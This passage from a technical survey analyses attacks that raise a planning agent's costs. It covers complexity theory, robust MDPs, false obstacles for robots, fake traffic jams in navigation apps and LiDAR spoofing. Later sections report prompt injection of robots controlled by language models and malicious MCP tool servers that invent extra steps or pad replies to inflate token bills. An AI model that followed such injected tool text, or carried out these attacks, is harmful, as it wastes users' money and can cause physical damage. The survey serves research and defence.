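| plans of polynomial length | cheapest plan | NP | Σ₂ᵖ |
| no preconditions, at most two effects | cheapest plan | NP | Σ₂ᵖ |
| preconditions all positive, one effect | any plan at all | P | NP |
| no preconditions, one effect, unequal costs | cheapest plan | P | NP |
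| no preconditions, one effect, equal costs | cheapest plan | P | P |

In the general case, the attack is no harder than the planning, but only because planning is so hard. A problem with a short description can require a very long plan. For example, the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with thirty discs takes more than a billion moves. A computer with enough memory to tell whether a short enough plan exists can also test, one by one, the situations the attacker could create, reusing the same memory each time. So an attacker could in principle translate the search for the most damaging corruption into an ordinary planning task and give it to an ordinary planner.

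Most agents have much shorter plans, so the second row describes them better. A proposed plan of reasonable length is easy to check, which puts the follower's problem in NP. Checking a proposed attack is harder, because confirming that it forces a cost of at least 10 means ruling out every plan with a lower cost. Problems where one choice has to succeed against every possible reply make up the class Σ₂ᵖ. When the network is written out in full, a single shortest-path search is enough to check an attack. Unless NP and Σ₂ᵖ are the same, any efficient translation of the attacker's problem into an ordinary planning task must sometimes produce exponentially long plans.

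All this assumes that the agent plans optimally. If it uses a fixed planner that always finishes quickly, the attacker can run a copy of that planner on each proposed attack to find the cost of the resulting plan. For short attacks, this puts the attacker's problem back in NP. Attacks on such an agent are therefore easier to compute, and the fast planner's inflated costs in the experiments would be correct for an agent that used the same planner.

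The fourth row is surprising because blocking a task completely is easy on a network that is written out in full, where it only takes a minimum cut. The problem becomes hard when rules describe the network instead. Suppose an agent needs any one of many tools, and each tool needs three running servers. The servers come in pairs, and the attacker can take down either server in a pair, but only by working from the other one, so never both. To block the agent, the attacker has to choose one server from each pair so that every tool loses at least one. This is 3-SAT, with a variable for each pair and a clause for each tool.

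The hardness in the fifth row matters less in practice. In that row, the attacker spoils records the agent needs, and each record takes a certain effort to spoil and a different effort to restore. Choosing the best set of records to spoil within a budget is the knapsack problem, which, like the partition problem, is hard only when the numbers are very large.

### Interdicting an intruder's plan

Security researchers usually reverse the roles, so that the intruder plans and the defender interdicts. In *Optimal Interdiction of Attack Plans*, Letchford and Vorobeychik (2013) model an intruder that gains value from each goal it reaches and loses value with each action it takes, and a defender that loses value with each measure it uses to block actions. They proved that finding the defender's best choice is PSPACE-complete even when each measure blocks a single action.

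Their method works like Israeli and Wood's decomposition but uses a planner instead of the shortest-path search. They tested it on twenty competition problems with 46 to 490 actions and up to 27 goals. When a fast heuristic planner supplied the replies, all but one problem took 10 to 100 seconds. A fast planner may miss the best reply, so a slower, exact planner has to check the final answer.

They also tried a greedy method that blocks one goal of the current plan at a time. It did nearly as well as the exact method and used about a tenth of the memory on the larger problems. Greedy choice misses pairs like B1 and B2, so these results suggest that such pairs mattered little in these problems. They don't show whether such pairs would matter in a set of tools with deliberate backups. In a later overview, *Plan Interdiction Games*, Vorobeychik and Pritchard (2018) found that patching relatively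 few vulnerabilities considerably reduced a network's exposure.

### Actions that can fail

Tools sometimes fail, but if the agent can try again, the planning task hardly changes. Letchford and Vorobeychik divide the action's cost by its chance of success, so a tool that costs 1 and works half the time has an expected cost of 2. An attacker who makes a tool less reliable therefore adds a delay. To raise the expected cost of the route through B1 and B2 to that of L, the attacker has to reduce each tool's chance of success to one in nine.

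Failures with other consequences need a richer model, the Markov decision process (MDP). Like a graph, an MDP has states and actions, but an action leads to each possible next state with a certain probability. A plan becomes a policy, a rule that gives an action for every state, and the agent looks for the policy with the lowest expected cost. (Much of the literature maximises rewards instead.) Writing down a general MDP requires listing all its states. When Letchford and Vorobeychik extended their method to MDPs, it ran out of memory on problems with more than 16 facts. With 16 facts, it used about twenty times as much memory as the version without chance.

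A factored MDP avoids listing every state by describing states with variables and specifying how each variable's chance of changing depends on a few others. *Near-Optimal Interdiction of Factored MDPs* (Panda and Vorobeychik, 2017) uses this form to choose which actions to block. *Scalable Initial State Interdiction for Factored MDPs* (Panda and Vorobeychik, 2018) has the interdictor change the starting state instead. This covers blocking an action too, because "B1 works" can be one of the variables.

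Changing the starting state turns the two-move game into a single search, because solving an MDP gives the best expected cost from every state. In the refund example, the six "works" facts have 64 combinations. Someone with a table of the agent's cost for each combination could find the cost of 10 by checking only the 22 that differ from the real one in at most two places. With sixty variables, the table would have more than 10¹⁸ entries, so Panda and Vorobeychik approximated it. One version uses a weighted sum of yes-or-no patterns and chooses the starting state with an integer program. Another trains a neural network by reinforcement learning, in which software learns from repeated trials, and then improves the starting state step by step.

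The tests of these methods used problems with up to 60 binary variables, about keeping computers running, choosing university courses and fighting wildfires. All the methods did much better than no change or random changes, and they had similar results. The versions based on learning scaled best. But every method was approximate, and nobody computed the exact optimum for comparison, so we cannot tell from these tests how much damage a perfect interdictor could have done.

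An outsider rarely knows the agent's whole starting state, so Panda and Vorobeychik also hid 40% of the variables from the interdictor. Averaging over 500 random guesses at the hidden values worked considerably better than preparing for the single worst case. An attacker who knows only part of an agent's situation could use the same approach.

### Independent and coupled uncertainty

The probabilities in an MDP often come from limited data, and an attacker may be able to influence them. A robust MDP replaces each probability distribution with a set of possible ones, and the goal is to find the policy with the lowest worst-case cost. Unlike in interdiction, the agent moves first by committing to a policy, and the adversary then picks the most damaging probabilities from the set.

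The problem is much easier if the adversary's choice in one state does not limit its choices in others. Let c(s,a) be the cost of action a in state s, let 𝒰(s,a) be the set of possible distributions over the next state, and let γ be a factor slightly below 1 that reduces the weight of later costs. The worst-case costs V then satisfy

$$V(s)=\min_{a}\ \max_{p\in\mathcal{U}(s,a)}\ \Big[c(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s')\,V(s')\Big].$$

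The adversary's best choice at s depends only on the costs of the states that can follow. Value iteration therefore works much as it does in an ordinary MDP, updating each state's cost from those of its possible successors until the values converge. Sets of this kind are called rectangular and correspond to per-node budgets.

Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, extended this to adversaries whose choices for different actions in the same state depend on each other. The agent may then do better by choosing at random. Suppose the adversary can delay only one of the two payment tools, by 8 units, and the agent cannot see which. If the agent always calls B1, the call at u takes 9 units in the worst case. If it chooses between the tools by tossing a coin, the call takes 5 units on average, whichever tool the adversary delays. Choosing at random would not help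 if the adversary could delay both tools.

Once the choices in different states depend on each other, the problem is NP-hard in general. Wiesemann and colleagues proved that this holds even if the agent's policy is fixed and the only question is how badly it can turn out. That question is trivial on a drawn network, where the attacker just picks the k edges on the agent's fixed route with the largest possible delays. In an MDP, changes that do little harm alone can reinforce each other. For example, one change may send the agent to a state it would otherwise almost never reach, and another may make that state much worse for the agent.

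In *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice*, Mannor, Mebel and Xu (2012) studied a limit on the number of states whose costs or probabilities may differ from their expected values, the closest counterpart of a total budget. They proved the problem NP-hard by a reduction from vertex cover, as others did for interdiction on a network written out in full. If only the costs can change, the problem can be solved in polynomial time, because cost changes don't alter how often a fixed policy visits each state and so don't affect one another.

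That result requires an agent that may choose at random. Designers often prefer deterministic policies because they are easier to test and certify. *Robust Deterministic Policies for Markov Decision Processes under Budgeted Uncertainty* (Wu, Demeulemeester and Matuschke, 2024) shows that finding the best one is NP-hard even for a process with two steps and a single changed reward. For that case, the paper gives an efficient method that guarantees almost a fifth of the best worst-case reward. With more steps and more changes, no efficient method can guarantee any fixed fraction of it unless P = NP.

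The problem is harder still when probabilities are uncertain. With two changes, deciding whether any deterministic policy guarantees a reward above zero is NP-hard. The general problem is Σ₂ᵖ-hard, so under standard assumptions no integer program of polynomial size can express it. By the same reasoning, Israeli and Wood's single program has no compact equivalent for Stackelberg planning with short plans.

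A total budget becomes manageable again if the attacker spends it during the run and the agent notices each strike. Mannor and colleagues add the remaining budget to the description of the state and work backwards from the end. Suppose each strike adds a delay of 8 to an action just after the agent has chosen it. At u, an attacker with at least one strike left can make the payment take 9, whichever tool the agent calls. From s, an attacker can therefore force a total time of 10 with one strike and 18 with two. If the agent could see the same delays in advance, the totals would be 3 and 10. The backup payment tool helps only if the agent sees the delay before making the call.

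*Tractable Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, Si and Wang, 2024) showed that rectangular sets are essentially the only ones for which the state-by-state method works whatever the rewards are. For these sets, *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (Suilen and Pérez, 2026) proved that a standard algorithm takes polynomial time if the adversary chooses independently for every action and γ is fixed, but a polynomial-time method for every γ would settle a long-standing open question about parity games, a type of two-player game on graphs. Rectangular problems are still fast to solve in practice. *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann, 2026) describes methods that are often only a logarithmic factor slower than solving an ordinary MDP.

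These running times are all given in terms of the number of states. A world model with thirty independent true-or-false facts has about a billion states, so even the easy cases require working through that many unless the solver can use the structure of the rules or accept an approximation.

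## How well does the model fit robots and route planners?

Robots and route planners fit the interdiction model better than the other agents considered here, because their planning graph is usually small enough to write down. A road network is already a graph. A robot's software builds one from a floor map, as *Modelling and Model-Checking a ROS2 Multi-Robot System using Timed Rebeca* (2025) describes for ROS 2, a widely used collection of robot software. The map is a greyscale image in which each pixel's shade shows whether that spot is occupied. The software turns the image into a grid of cells and searches it with an algorithm such as A\*, which works like Dijkstra's algorithm but first tries the cells that seem closest to the goal.

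Each free cell is a node, with edges to its free neighbours. Many robots use a cost map, which also gives each cell a penalty for how undesirable it is to drive there, for instance because a wall is close. An edge's length is then the distance plus the penalty of the cell it enters. Raising a cell's penalty lengthens every edge into that cell, and marking the cell as occupied removes those edges. The robot in *Maze Runner* (2026) plans on a grid of 333 × 612 cells, and A\* finds its route in 6 milliseconds. At that speed, an attacker with a copy of the map could test 10,000 single changes in a minute.

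When the map changes, the robot searches again from its current position. Robots often use a global planner, which searches the whole grid, and a local controller, which steers along the route and around small obstacles. In *Integration of a Graph-Based Path Planner and Mixed-Integer MPC for Robot Navigation* (2025), the controller triggers a new route search when it can't get past an unmapped obstacle, and in one case the search took 11 milliseconds.

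### One false obstacle

*Exploring Adversarial Obstacle Attacks in Search-based Path Planning for Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Szvoren, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment closest to the theory. A malicious program adds one false obstacle to the robot's cost map and changes nothing in the building. It tries the obstacle at every step of the planned route, runs A\* each time, and keeps the position that makes the new route longest without blocking every route. This is the search for the single most vital edge, with an obstacle in place of the edge.

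| Map | Mean delay | Increase in travel time |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated warehouse, 23 destinations | 17.8 s | 36% |
| Tunnel, real robot | 10.1 s | 86% |
| T-wall, real robot | 1.6 s | 10% |
| Turn, real robot | 0.2 s | 2% |

The real robot was a four-legged Unitree Go1, which made three runs with the attack and three without it on each map. The cost inflation factor ranged from 1.02 to 1.86 for the same attack. The theory predicts a spread like this, since an attacker with one removal can add only the difference in cost between the best route and the best one that avoids the removed part. That difference was larger for the tunnel, which had no short way round, than for the turn, which had one.

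Szvoren and colleagues reported delays but not the lengths of the new routes, so their results don't show how accurately the computed length predicts the delay. The program searches while the robot is moving, and 8.7% of the simulated attacks failed because the obstacle appeared too late or in a poor position. Obstacles that appeared early often caused smaller delays, because the robot had less ground to retrace. An obstacle that appears just before the robot reaches it can make the whole trip longer than z\*(1), which is computed as if the planner had information about the damage from the start.

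### Forcing a chosen route

Some attackers care which route the planner takes rather than how long it is. The owner of a toll road wants traffic on that road, and a thief may want a delivery robot to pass a particular alley. *Attacking Shortest Paths by Cutting Edges* (Miller, Shafi and colleagues, 2022) calls this problem Force Path Cut. The attacker chooses a target path from s to t and removes edges outside it until it is shorter than every remaining alternative. Each edge has a known removal cost, and the attacker tries to minimize the total.

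A shorter target can be harder to force than a longer one. In the refund example, making L the shortest path takes two removals, B1 and B2. Making A3 followed by B1 the shortest takes three, even though that path has a length of only 4. The attacker has to remove A1 and A2, and also B2, because A3 followed by B2 is as short as the target.

Miller and colleagues solve the problem with an algorithm called PATHATTACK, which repeats four steps:

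1. Find the shortest path, other than the target, in what remains of the network.
2. If it is longer than the target, stop.
3. Otherwise, add a rule that the attack must cut at least one edge of this path.
4. Find a cheap set of edges that satisfies every rule so far, restore all other edges and go back to step 1.

Suppose L is the target. The first path is A1 and B1, so the first rule is that the attack must cut one of them. If it cuts A1, the next path is A2 and B1, so the second rule is that it must cut A2 or B1. Cutting B1 alone satisfies both rules but leaves A1 and B2 open, which gives a third rule. If ties go to the look-ups, the algorithm stops after five rules, when B1 and B2 are the only pair that satisfies them all. The loop resembles Israeli and Wood's method of ruling out attacks one path at a time, but here the target's length is fixed in advance, which determines the paths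 the attack has to break.

Step 4 is the set cover problem, which is itself NP-hard, so PATHATTACK approximates it. The greedy version keeps choosing the edge that breaks the most unbroken paths per unit of cost. If the algorithm has listed m paths by the time it stops, the attack costs at most

$$1+\frac12+\frac13+\dots+\frac1m$$

times the minimum. This sum grows like the logarithm of m. It is about 2.3 for five paths and 7.5 for a thousand. A second version allows fractions of edges, treats the fractions as probabilities and draws the edges at random, with a similar guarantee. Miller and colleagues also proved that Force Path Cut is APX-hard, so no polynomial-time method can come arbitrarily close to the minimum unless P = NP.

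The guarantee is weak if m becomes enormous, which is unavoidable in some networks. Take the earlier road with 201 main edges and 101 detours beside each, and let the target be a separate route of 301 edges. The attacker must remove 101 edges, but if it could remove fractions of edges, a total of less than two would break every competing path. The greedy bound also holds relative to that fractional total, so the sum above must exceed 50 before the algorithm can stop. By then it has listed more than 10²¹ paths.

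Miller and colleagues ran more than 16,000 experiments on seven kinds of synthetic network and seven real ones, the largest with over 8 million edges. The targets were the 100th, 200th, 400th and 800th shortest paths between two points, and the best attack was the one that removed the least total edge length. The version with random draws found the best attack more than 86% of the time. The greedy version ran for over a day without finishing on square lattices with edges of equal length, probably because so many paths there are equally short. A simple comparison method repeatedly cut the shortest permitted edge of the current shortest path.

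On road networks and square lattices, PATHATTACK's cost was only slightly lower than the simple method's and it took about ten times as long, so the simple method is nearly good enough for an attacker on a road map. The two methods also had similar costs on the Chilean power grid and a laboratory's computer network. On random graphs, internet routing networks, links between Wikipedia pages and a network of co-authors, PATHATTACK reduced the cost substantially. Miller and colleagues connect the difference to clustering, the tendency of a node's neighbours to be linked to each other. Clustering can't be the whole explanation, because the purely random graphs had almost none and still showed large savings.

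Forcing traffic through one chosen junction was harder on roads and lattices. The attacker can choose among many paths through the junction, and on these networks an exhaustive search often found smaller attacks than the faster methods did.

### False traffic jams

Navigation apps estimate the travel time on each road partly from the speeds of their users' phones, so an attacker who imitates slow-moving phones can add a false delay to an edge. Ben Sinai, Partush and colleagues (2014), in *Exploiting Social Navigation*, did this to Waze on a university campus in Haifa with 15 simulated phones. Parked phones had no effect. The phones had to move along the road at 70 km/h first and then slow down, because Waze compared current speeds with earlier ones. Waze then replaced a suggested route of 1.5 km and 3 minutes with one of 1.6 km and 4 minutes. These are the app's rounded estimates, not measured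 driving times. Ben Sinai and colleagues did not test false road closures because of the risk to other users.

In *Defending against Sybil Devices in Crowdsourced Mapping Services*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2015) found that one simulated car could make Waze show a jam on a road with no other users. When other users were present, Waze gave the larger group's speed more weight than a plain average would. By the researchers' formula, three fake cars at 10 mph and one real car at 65 mph give about 13 mph, compared with a plain average of 24. A false jam changed the route only when it made a detour look faster, just as a false delay on B1 and B2 has no effect until it reaches 8. The tests took place on empty roads, mostly before dawn, so they didn't measure delays to real drivers. The false jams didn't appear on Google Maps, but false accident reports did.

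In 2020 the artist Simon Weckert made Google Maps show a traffic jam by pulling 99 phones along a street in a handcart. According to Android Authority's *A guy carted 99 phones around to create traffic jams* (2020), each phone was using Maps for navigation, and the jam appeared only while the cart kept moving. *Digital Eyes on the Road* (2026) still lists such "ghost cars" as a weakness of navigation services.

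*On the Impact of Sybil-based Attacks on Mobile Crowdsensing for Transportation* (Söderhäll, Alimadadi and Papadimitratos, 2025) estimates the delay to drivers in a simulation of Ingolstadt, Germany, with 187,500 vehicles over 24 hours. Half the vehicles used a navigation app that ran Dijkstra's algorithm on reported speeds. To divert a single driver, the attacker needed one fake vehicle on an empty road and between 4 and 12 on roads with other users. The effort depended on how much slower the second-best route was, as interdiction theory predicts.

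They then ran 54 attacks on larger groups of drivers. On average, the fake vehicles made up 3% of the app's users but 76% of its users on the attacked roads. Diverted drivers took 20% longer, a cost inflation factor of 1.2. This figure covers only the part of each trip that changed, so the effect on whole trips was smaller. Drivers who stayed on the attacked roads showed no clear change. Attacking the two or three best routes at once raised travel times more predictably than attacking successive stretches of a single route, which often left drivers an easy detour.

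Söderhäll and colleagues chose roads that many shortest routes use and checked them by eye. They didn't search for the most damaging set, so the 20% isn't the interdiction optimum. The simulation also breaks the assumption of fixed edge lengths, because diverted drivers slow one another down. In one attack, a single road received 110 extra app users. A false jam on one road can therefore create a real one on another, which doesn't happen when a single agent crosses a network.

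Two errors in Germany show the same effect with false blockages. On 29 May 2025, Google Maps showed many open motorways as closed. TechSpot's *German roads thrown into chaos after Google Maps mislabels highways as closed* (2025) describes how drivers left the motorways and caused long jams on smaller roads, while other apps correctly showed the motorways as clear. The cause was unclear, according to Engadget's *Google Maps falsely told drivers in Germany that roads across the country* (2025). On 10 March 2026, Google Maps showed part of the A3 motorway as closed for more than half a day, and the City of Wiesbaden complained of heavy extra traffic in *False Report Circulated for Hours*. These sources don't give an average delay for either error.

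### Hiding the destination

An interdictor needs to know where the agent is going. Blocking B1 and B2 achieves nothing if the agent only wanted the customer's ID, because the agent stops at u. Suttle, Milzman and colleagues (2025), in *Value of Information-based Deceptive Path Planning Under Adversarial Interventions*, asked how an agent can exploit this. Their observer watches the agent move and estimates the probability of each possible goal, giving a goal a higher probability as the agent gets closer to it. At some point, the observer makes one change to the graph, choosing the change that would most raise the agent's expected cost given those probabilities.

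The agent can respond by keeping the goals hard to tell apart, which lowers the expected damage of the observer's best change, or by heading towards a decoy so that the observer blocks a passage the agent doesn't need. Suttle and colleagues formulate each strategy as a linear program, with a parameter that trades deception against path length.

The tests used two small grids where the observer could place one obstacle at one of several marked points. The agent followed its deceptive path until the obstacle appeared, then took the shortest remaining route. The tests compared its total path lengths with those of older deception methods, which assume that the observer only watches, and with those of a cautious planner that prepares for the worst obstacle.

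The new methods did best when the obstacle appeared in steps 1 to 5 on the first grid or steps 19 to 30 on the second, when the agent's position still revealed a lot about its goal and a detour still added a lot to its route. In those ranges they matched or beat the cautious planner, although one older method overtook them after step 26 on the second grid. At other steps, the results were mixed. The observer in these tests never suspects deception, which makes the agent's task easier. The methods would be less useful for a robot that takes the same route every day, since it would have little to hide.

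### Robots that plan with language models

Some robots use a language model to plan their movements, so any text the robot reads can affect its plan. Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *PINA*, optimised malicious text against an indoor navigation agent and an outdoor one. They measured success weighted by path length, which scores a failed run as 0 and a successful run as the shortest possible path length divided by the length travelled. Under attack, the indoor agent's score fell from 14.3% to 3.6% with GPT-3.5 and from 20% to 5.6% with GPT-4.

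These drops can't be converted into a cost inflation factor. A score of 25% could mean that every run succeeded on a path four times as long as the shortest one, or that a quarter of the runs succeeded on the shortest path and the rest failed. Liu and colleagues give an average path length under attack but not without one. They count an attack as successful when the mission fails, which suggests that most of the damage was failure rather than delay. The indoor agent also navigated poorly before the attack.

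Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi (2026) tested simulated kitchen robots controlled by GPT-4o-mini in *When Prompts Control Robots*. They added malicious text either to the task or to the robot's description of the scene, as if the robot had read a notice on the wall. The text made robots perform harmful actions and complete less of their work, and an attack on one robot could affect others that shared the same call to the language model. One attack told the robot to break a mug it was supposed to put in the fridge. Once the mug is broken, no route leads to the goal. Neither study used a current model, so the success rates may be out of date.

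A result about language models that follow written street directions fits the graph model more closely. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey, reports that inserting or swapping words in the directions caused errors mostly at intersections, where the planner has to choose between edges.

### Obstacles, movement and collisions

One obstacle removes many edges at once. On a grid of 5 cm cells with diagonal moves, a box 50 cm square covers 100 cells and removes 458 edges. The budget should count obstacles, because counting edges would make this one box look like a huge attack. Israeli and Wood's program still works if each x represents an obstacle at one position, which delays every edge it covers, and false blockages still do no more damage than real ones.

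A single software setting can affect even more edges. Robots often treat obstacles as larger than they are to keep a safe distance. In *Incorporating Stochastic Models of Controller Behavior into Kinodynamic Efficiently Adaptive State Lattices* (2025), enlarging obstacles closed many corridors and sometimes left the robot with no route. An attacker who could change the amount of enlargement would affect the whole map with one edit.

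Robots also don't move from cell to cell. A route restricted to eight directions can be up to 8% longer than a straight line, so planners smooth it, and sharp turns add time that the route's length doesn't reflect. The error is larger when the local controller behaves differently from the planner. In *Maze Runner*, the robot met an unmapped pillar in the middle of its path and stopped half a metre away, although there was a 3.2 m gap on one side. The controller penalised leaving the path to the left and to the right equally, so it rated standing still as the best option. When the pillar stood 0.4 m to one side, the robot went round it and strayed at most 0.33 m from its path. The graph predicts a small detour in both cases.

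Sensors can correct a false map only where the robot gets close enough to see. A robot that takes a detour at the first junction may never look down the corridor that its map wrongly shows as blocked. Some robots also revise the map after touching an obstacle. In *Adaptive Cost-Map-based Path Planning in Partially Unknown Environments with Movable Obstacles* (2025), the robot tries to push obstacles aside, and if one is heavy, the robot raises the cost at that location, backs up and takes another route. In *NavPatch* (2026), a model interprets images and edits the cost map, for instance to mark a curtain as passable. If an attacker caused such a model to mistake a wall for a curtain, the map would contain a fabricated action.

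Attackers can also corrupt the sensor data that a robot uses for planning. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) describes using mirrors to attack LiDAR, which measures distances with laser pulses. Six mirrors made the software detect a nonexistent vehicle with 74% confidence, and other mirrors hid a real traffic cone. The attack in *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026) corrupts the robot's estimate of its own position, so the robot plans from the wrong node. That study measured the error in the estimated path, but not how much longer the journey became.

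The phantom vehicle is a false blockage and may cause a detour or a stop, but the hidden cone may cause a crash. *SoK* (2025), a survey of attacks on the sensors of self-driving vehicles, links such attacks to collisions, drifting and leaving the road. A collision has no natural length. An analyst could assign it a length of 1,000, but the computed optimum would then depend mostly on that number. A robot also risks more than a refund agent when it ignores a suspicious report. A refund agent that doubts an outage notice can call B1 and lose little if the notice was true, whereas a robot that drives through a suspected phantom may hit something real.

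## How much have corrupted tool outputs raised the costs of language-model agents?

A language-model agent's costs are easier to measure than a robot's risk of collision, because model providers charge by the token and log every call. Published measurements of the cost inflation factor run from about 1 to 658. Attacks that make tools fail produce factors near the bottom of that range, and attacks that invent extra steps produce the highest. Much of this difference comes from what each study counted as a cost and when its software stopped a run.

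### A tool server that adds steps

The figure of 658 comes from *Beyond Max Tokens* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), which studied a malicious tool server. Such a server offers tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting the two. The attacker controlled the tool's description and the text of its replies, but not the user's request, the model or the agent's own instructions. The attack began only after the agent had called the tool for a legitimate reason. The server then presented one simple call as a long procedure, had the agent write a lot of text at each stage, and returned the correct result at the end. These stages are fabricated actions because they exist only in the attacker's description.

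The agent was a simulator running one of six models. The tasks came from ToolBench (261 requests) and BFCL (203 requests), two collections that test whether a model calls tools correctly. Each task needed a single tool, which returned placeholder data. The cost measure was output tokens per request. The table gives the BFCL results.

| Model | Tokens normally | Tokens under attack | Cost inflation factor | Success normally | Success under attack |
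|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 87 | 57,255 | 658 | 83.8% | 78.2% |
| Llama-DeepSeek-70B | 157 | 68,464 | 436 | 95.4% | 76.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 195 | 77,052 | 395 | 100% | 93.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 389 | 67,656 | 174 | 88.8% | 83.3% |
| Qwen-3-32B | 770 | 67,585 | 88 | 98.5% | 82.7% |
| Seed-32B | 950 | 90,298 | 95 | 98.0% | 92.4% |

The last column counts only runs in which the agent followed the long procedure and answered correctly, so it may somewhat understate how many tasks the agents completed. Most users would have noticed only the higher bill.

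The execution cap explains most of the pattern in the factors. The agent could make up to six tool calls and write at most 16,384 tokens at each, for a maximum of 98,304 tokens. Across both benchmarks, the totals under attack were between 58% and 92% of that maximum, while the normal totals varied far more, from 87 tokens to 1,298. The factor therefore depends mainly on how few tokens the agent normally used. Mistral Large had the highest factor on BFCL although it wrote the fewest tokens under attack. The lowest factor in the study was 66, for Seed-32B on ToolBench, where the cap limited the factor to 76.

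Allowing twelve calls instead of six would double the ceiling and probably raise the factors too. When Zhou and colleagues tightened the limits, the attack tended to use up the remaining allowance. The figure of 658 therefore partly reflects the simulator's settings. Interdiction theory could not have produced it at any budget, because a task with one tool is a network with one edge, and the extra cost came from steps outside that network.

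An automated search refined the server's wording by trying small edits and building on the ones that worked. The search improved the attack but wasn't essential. A handwritten version had already raised usage to between 32,853 and 71,032 tokens per request, with success rates of 50% to 89%.

Token counts also understate the harm to whoever runs the model. Energy use rose by a factor of 100 to 560. The long runs filled between 35% and 74% of the memory that the hardware reserves for ongoing conversations, compared with a normal level of less than 1% in most cases. An unrelated workload on the same machines ran at about half its usual speed, so other users would have waited longer.

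### False timeouts and oversized replies

In *Bounded Autonomy*, Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026) compared several attacks on one agent, including an attack that resembles interdiction. They used τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves a simulated customer and changes records through tools. Their 127 test tasks covered airlines, retail, telecoms, banking and a small practice domain. They were testing a defence, but the figures here are for the undefended agent. That agent had more guidance than most, since it received a public list of subtasks with their order and permitted tools. It could take at most 100 steps and 35 minutes per task.

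The attacker could alter tool outputs, including error messages. Cost was the total number of input and output tokens across all calls to the model, Qwen3.8-Flash.

| Attack, at its strongest | Tokens per task | Cost inflation factor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 179,400 | 1 |
| Four false timeouts | 218,300 | 1.2 |
| Four persistent payloads of 128 kilobytes | 274,700 | 1.5 |
| One oversized reply with 512 kilobytes of padding | 912,800 | 5.1 |

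With a second model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the factors were about 1.3, 1.6 and 5.2, in the same order.

Of these attacks, the timeouts are the closest to interdiction because they remove existing actions. They differ slightly from false blockages because the attacker intercepted each call before it reached the tool, so the call really did fail, but a later attempt could succeed. An edge therefore disappears for one attempt and then returns, much as roads reopen in Bar-Noy and Schieber's version of the Canadian Traveller's Problem. An agent that just tries again makes one more call. Four timeouts added 38,900 tokens on average, or about 9,700 each.

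On this benchmark, a few brief tool failures added far fewer tokens than one padded reply. This doesn't show that interdiction is a weak attack in general, because Chen and colleagues did not search for the four calls whose failure would do the most damage. In the refund example, nearly all the damage comes from one particular pair of edges. The attacks also didn't have equal budgets in any obvious sense, since the four error messages contained about one kilobyte of text in total and the oversized reply contained 512 kilobytes.

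The token averages also don't account for a large fall in task success. The agent completed 76% of its tasks without an attack, 57% with four persistent payloads and only 43% with four timeouts. A run that gives up early stops using tokens, so failures lower the average. Dividing the tokens by the share of tasks completed gives about 236,000 tokens per completed task without an attack, 482,000 with the payloads and 508,000 with the timeouts. By this measure, the payloads increase token use by a factor of 2.0 and the timeouts by a factor of 2.2, so the timeouts now have the larger effect. The oversized reply still has by far the largest effect of the three. The published rates imply that the agent completed roughly 65% of its tasks under that attack, averaged over four payload sizes, which would put its factor near 6.

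In the experiment, a third of all tasks went from success to failure, whereas interdiction theory predicts a modest extra cost and no lost tasks. Every tool became available again after the fourth timeout at the latest, so in principle a route to the goal remained open, and a planner that minimises cost would have taken it.

The gap between the payloads and the oversized reply has a different cause. Each attack added a total of 512 kilobytes of text, very roughly 100,000 tokens. The oversized reply increased token use by 733,400, as if the model had read the padding about seven times, while the persistent payloads increased it by 95,300, or about one reading. Despite their name, the persistent payloads seem either to have stayed in the conversation only briefly or to have arrived shortly before the runs ended. They also reached the model as separate messages marked as coming from the user,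 which an ordinary tool provider could not normally send.

### Paying for the same text at every step

Rereading is the subject of Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*. Each time an agent sends its conversation back to the model, the provider charges for every earlier tool reply again. If the first request has P tokens, each reply adds T tokens and the agent makes N calls, the total input is

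$$N P+\frac{N(N-1)}{2}\,T.$$

The second term grows with the square of the number of calls, N. An attacker can raise T by padding the replies, or raise N by getting the agent to make more calls.

In most of the tests, the attacker controlled only the replies of a service that the agent's software already trusted. Over 243 runs with models from six families, including GPT-4o, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen-3-235B, the highest ratio of a run's total input to the input of its first call was 14,293. This ratio doesn't measure the increase over the same task without an attack, since a run without an attack also has a ratio well above 1. For example, if the first call has 1,000 input tokens and each later call's input is 1,000 tokens longer than the last, ten ordinary calls use 55,000 tokens, which gives a ratio of 55.

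Two other comparisons in the same work give much smaller factors. At the providers' list prices, the attacked runs cost $0.82 on average and the normal runs $0.014, a ratio of about 59, but the normal runs had a different task, so this ratio is not a cost inflation factor either. The fairest comparison used the same four-turn schedule with and without the attack. The factor ranged from 0.88 to 1.31, depending on the attack and the provider, and all the sessions finished.

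The matched figure is probably too low for a long-running agent, because fixing the number of turns rules out extra calls. An attacker who wants to run up a bill must first keep the agent from stopping, as the runs with Llama-3.3-70B show. The bluntest attack ended within two turns in all nine runs and averaged 23 on the first-call measure, while an attack that began with short, ordinary-looking replies and padded later ones scored 386.

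Zhang and colleagues also ran a small test with gpt-5.5, the most recent OpenAI model in any of these cost measurements. The agent had to read a three-page document, and the attacker added 400 tokens of padding to either the first page or each of the three. In all eight sessions, the agent read the three pages without extra page requests and answered correctly. Padding the first page alone added about 400 tokens to each of the three later calls. Padding every page added 404, then 812, then 1,214 tokens, and the last increase is a quarter of the input to the same call in a normal session. A single altered reply therefore lengthens every later edge on the route, whereas the classical formula sets each edge's length independently.

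Two other results they cite fall between these extremes. *Overthinking Loops in Agents* reports that malicious tools that trap the agent in loops can raise token use to as much as 142 times the normal level. The Clawdrain study, which used a tampered add-on in a realistic deployment, reports 6 to 7 times the normal level, and about 9 times when the task failed after heavy token use. The four results use different measures, so they can't be used to rank the attacks.

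### Longer reasoning and rewritten requests

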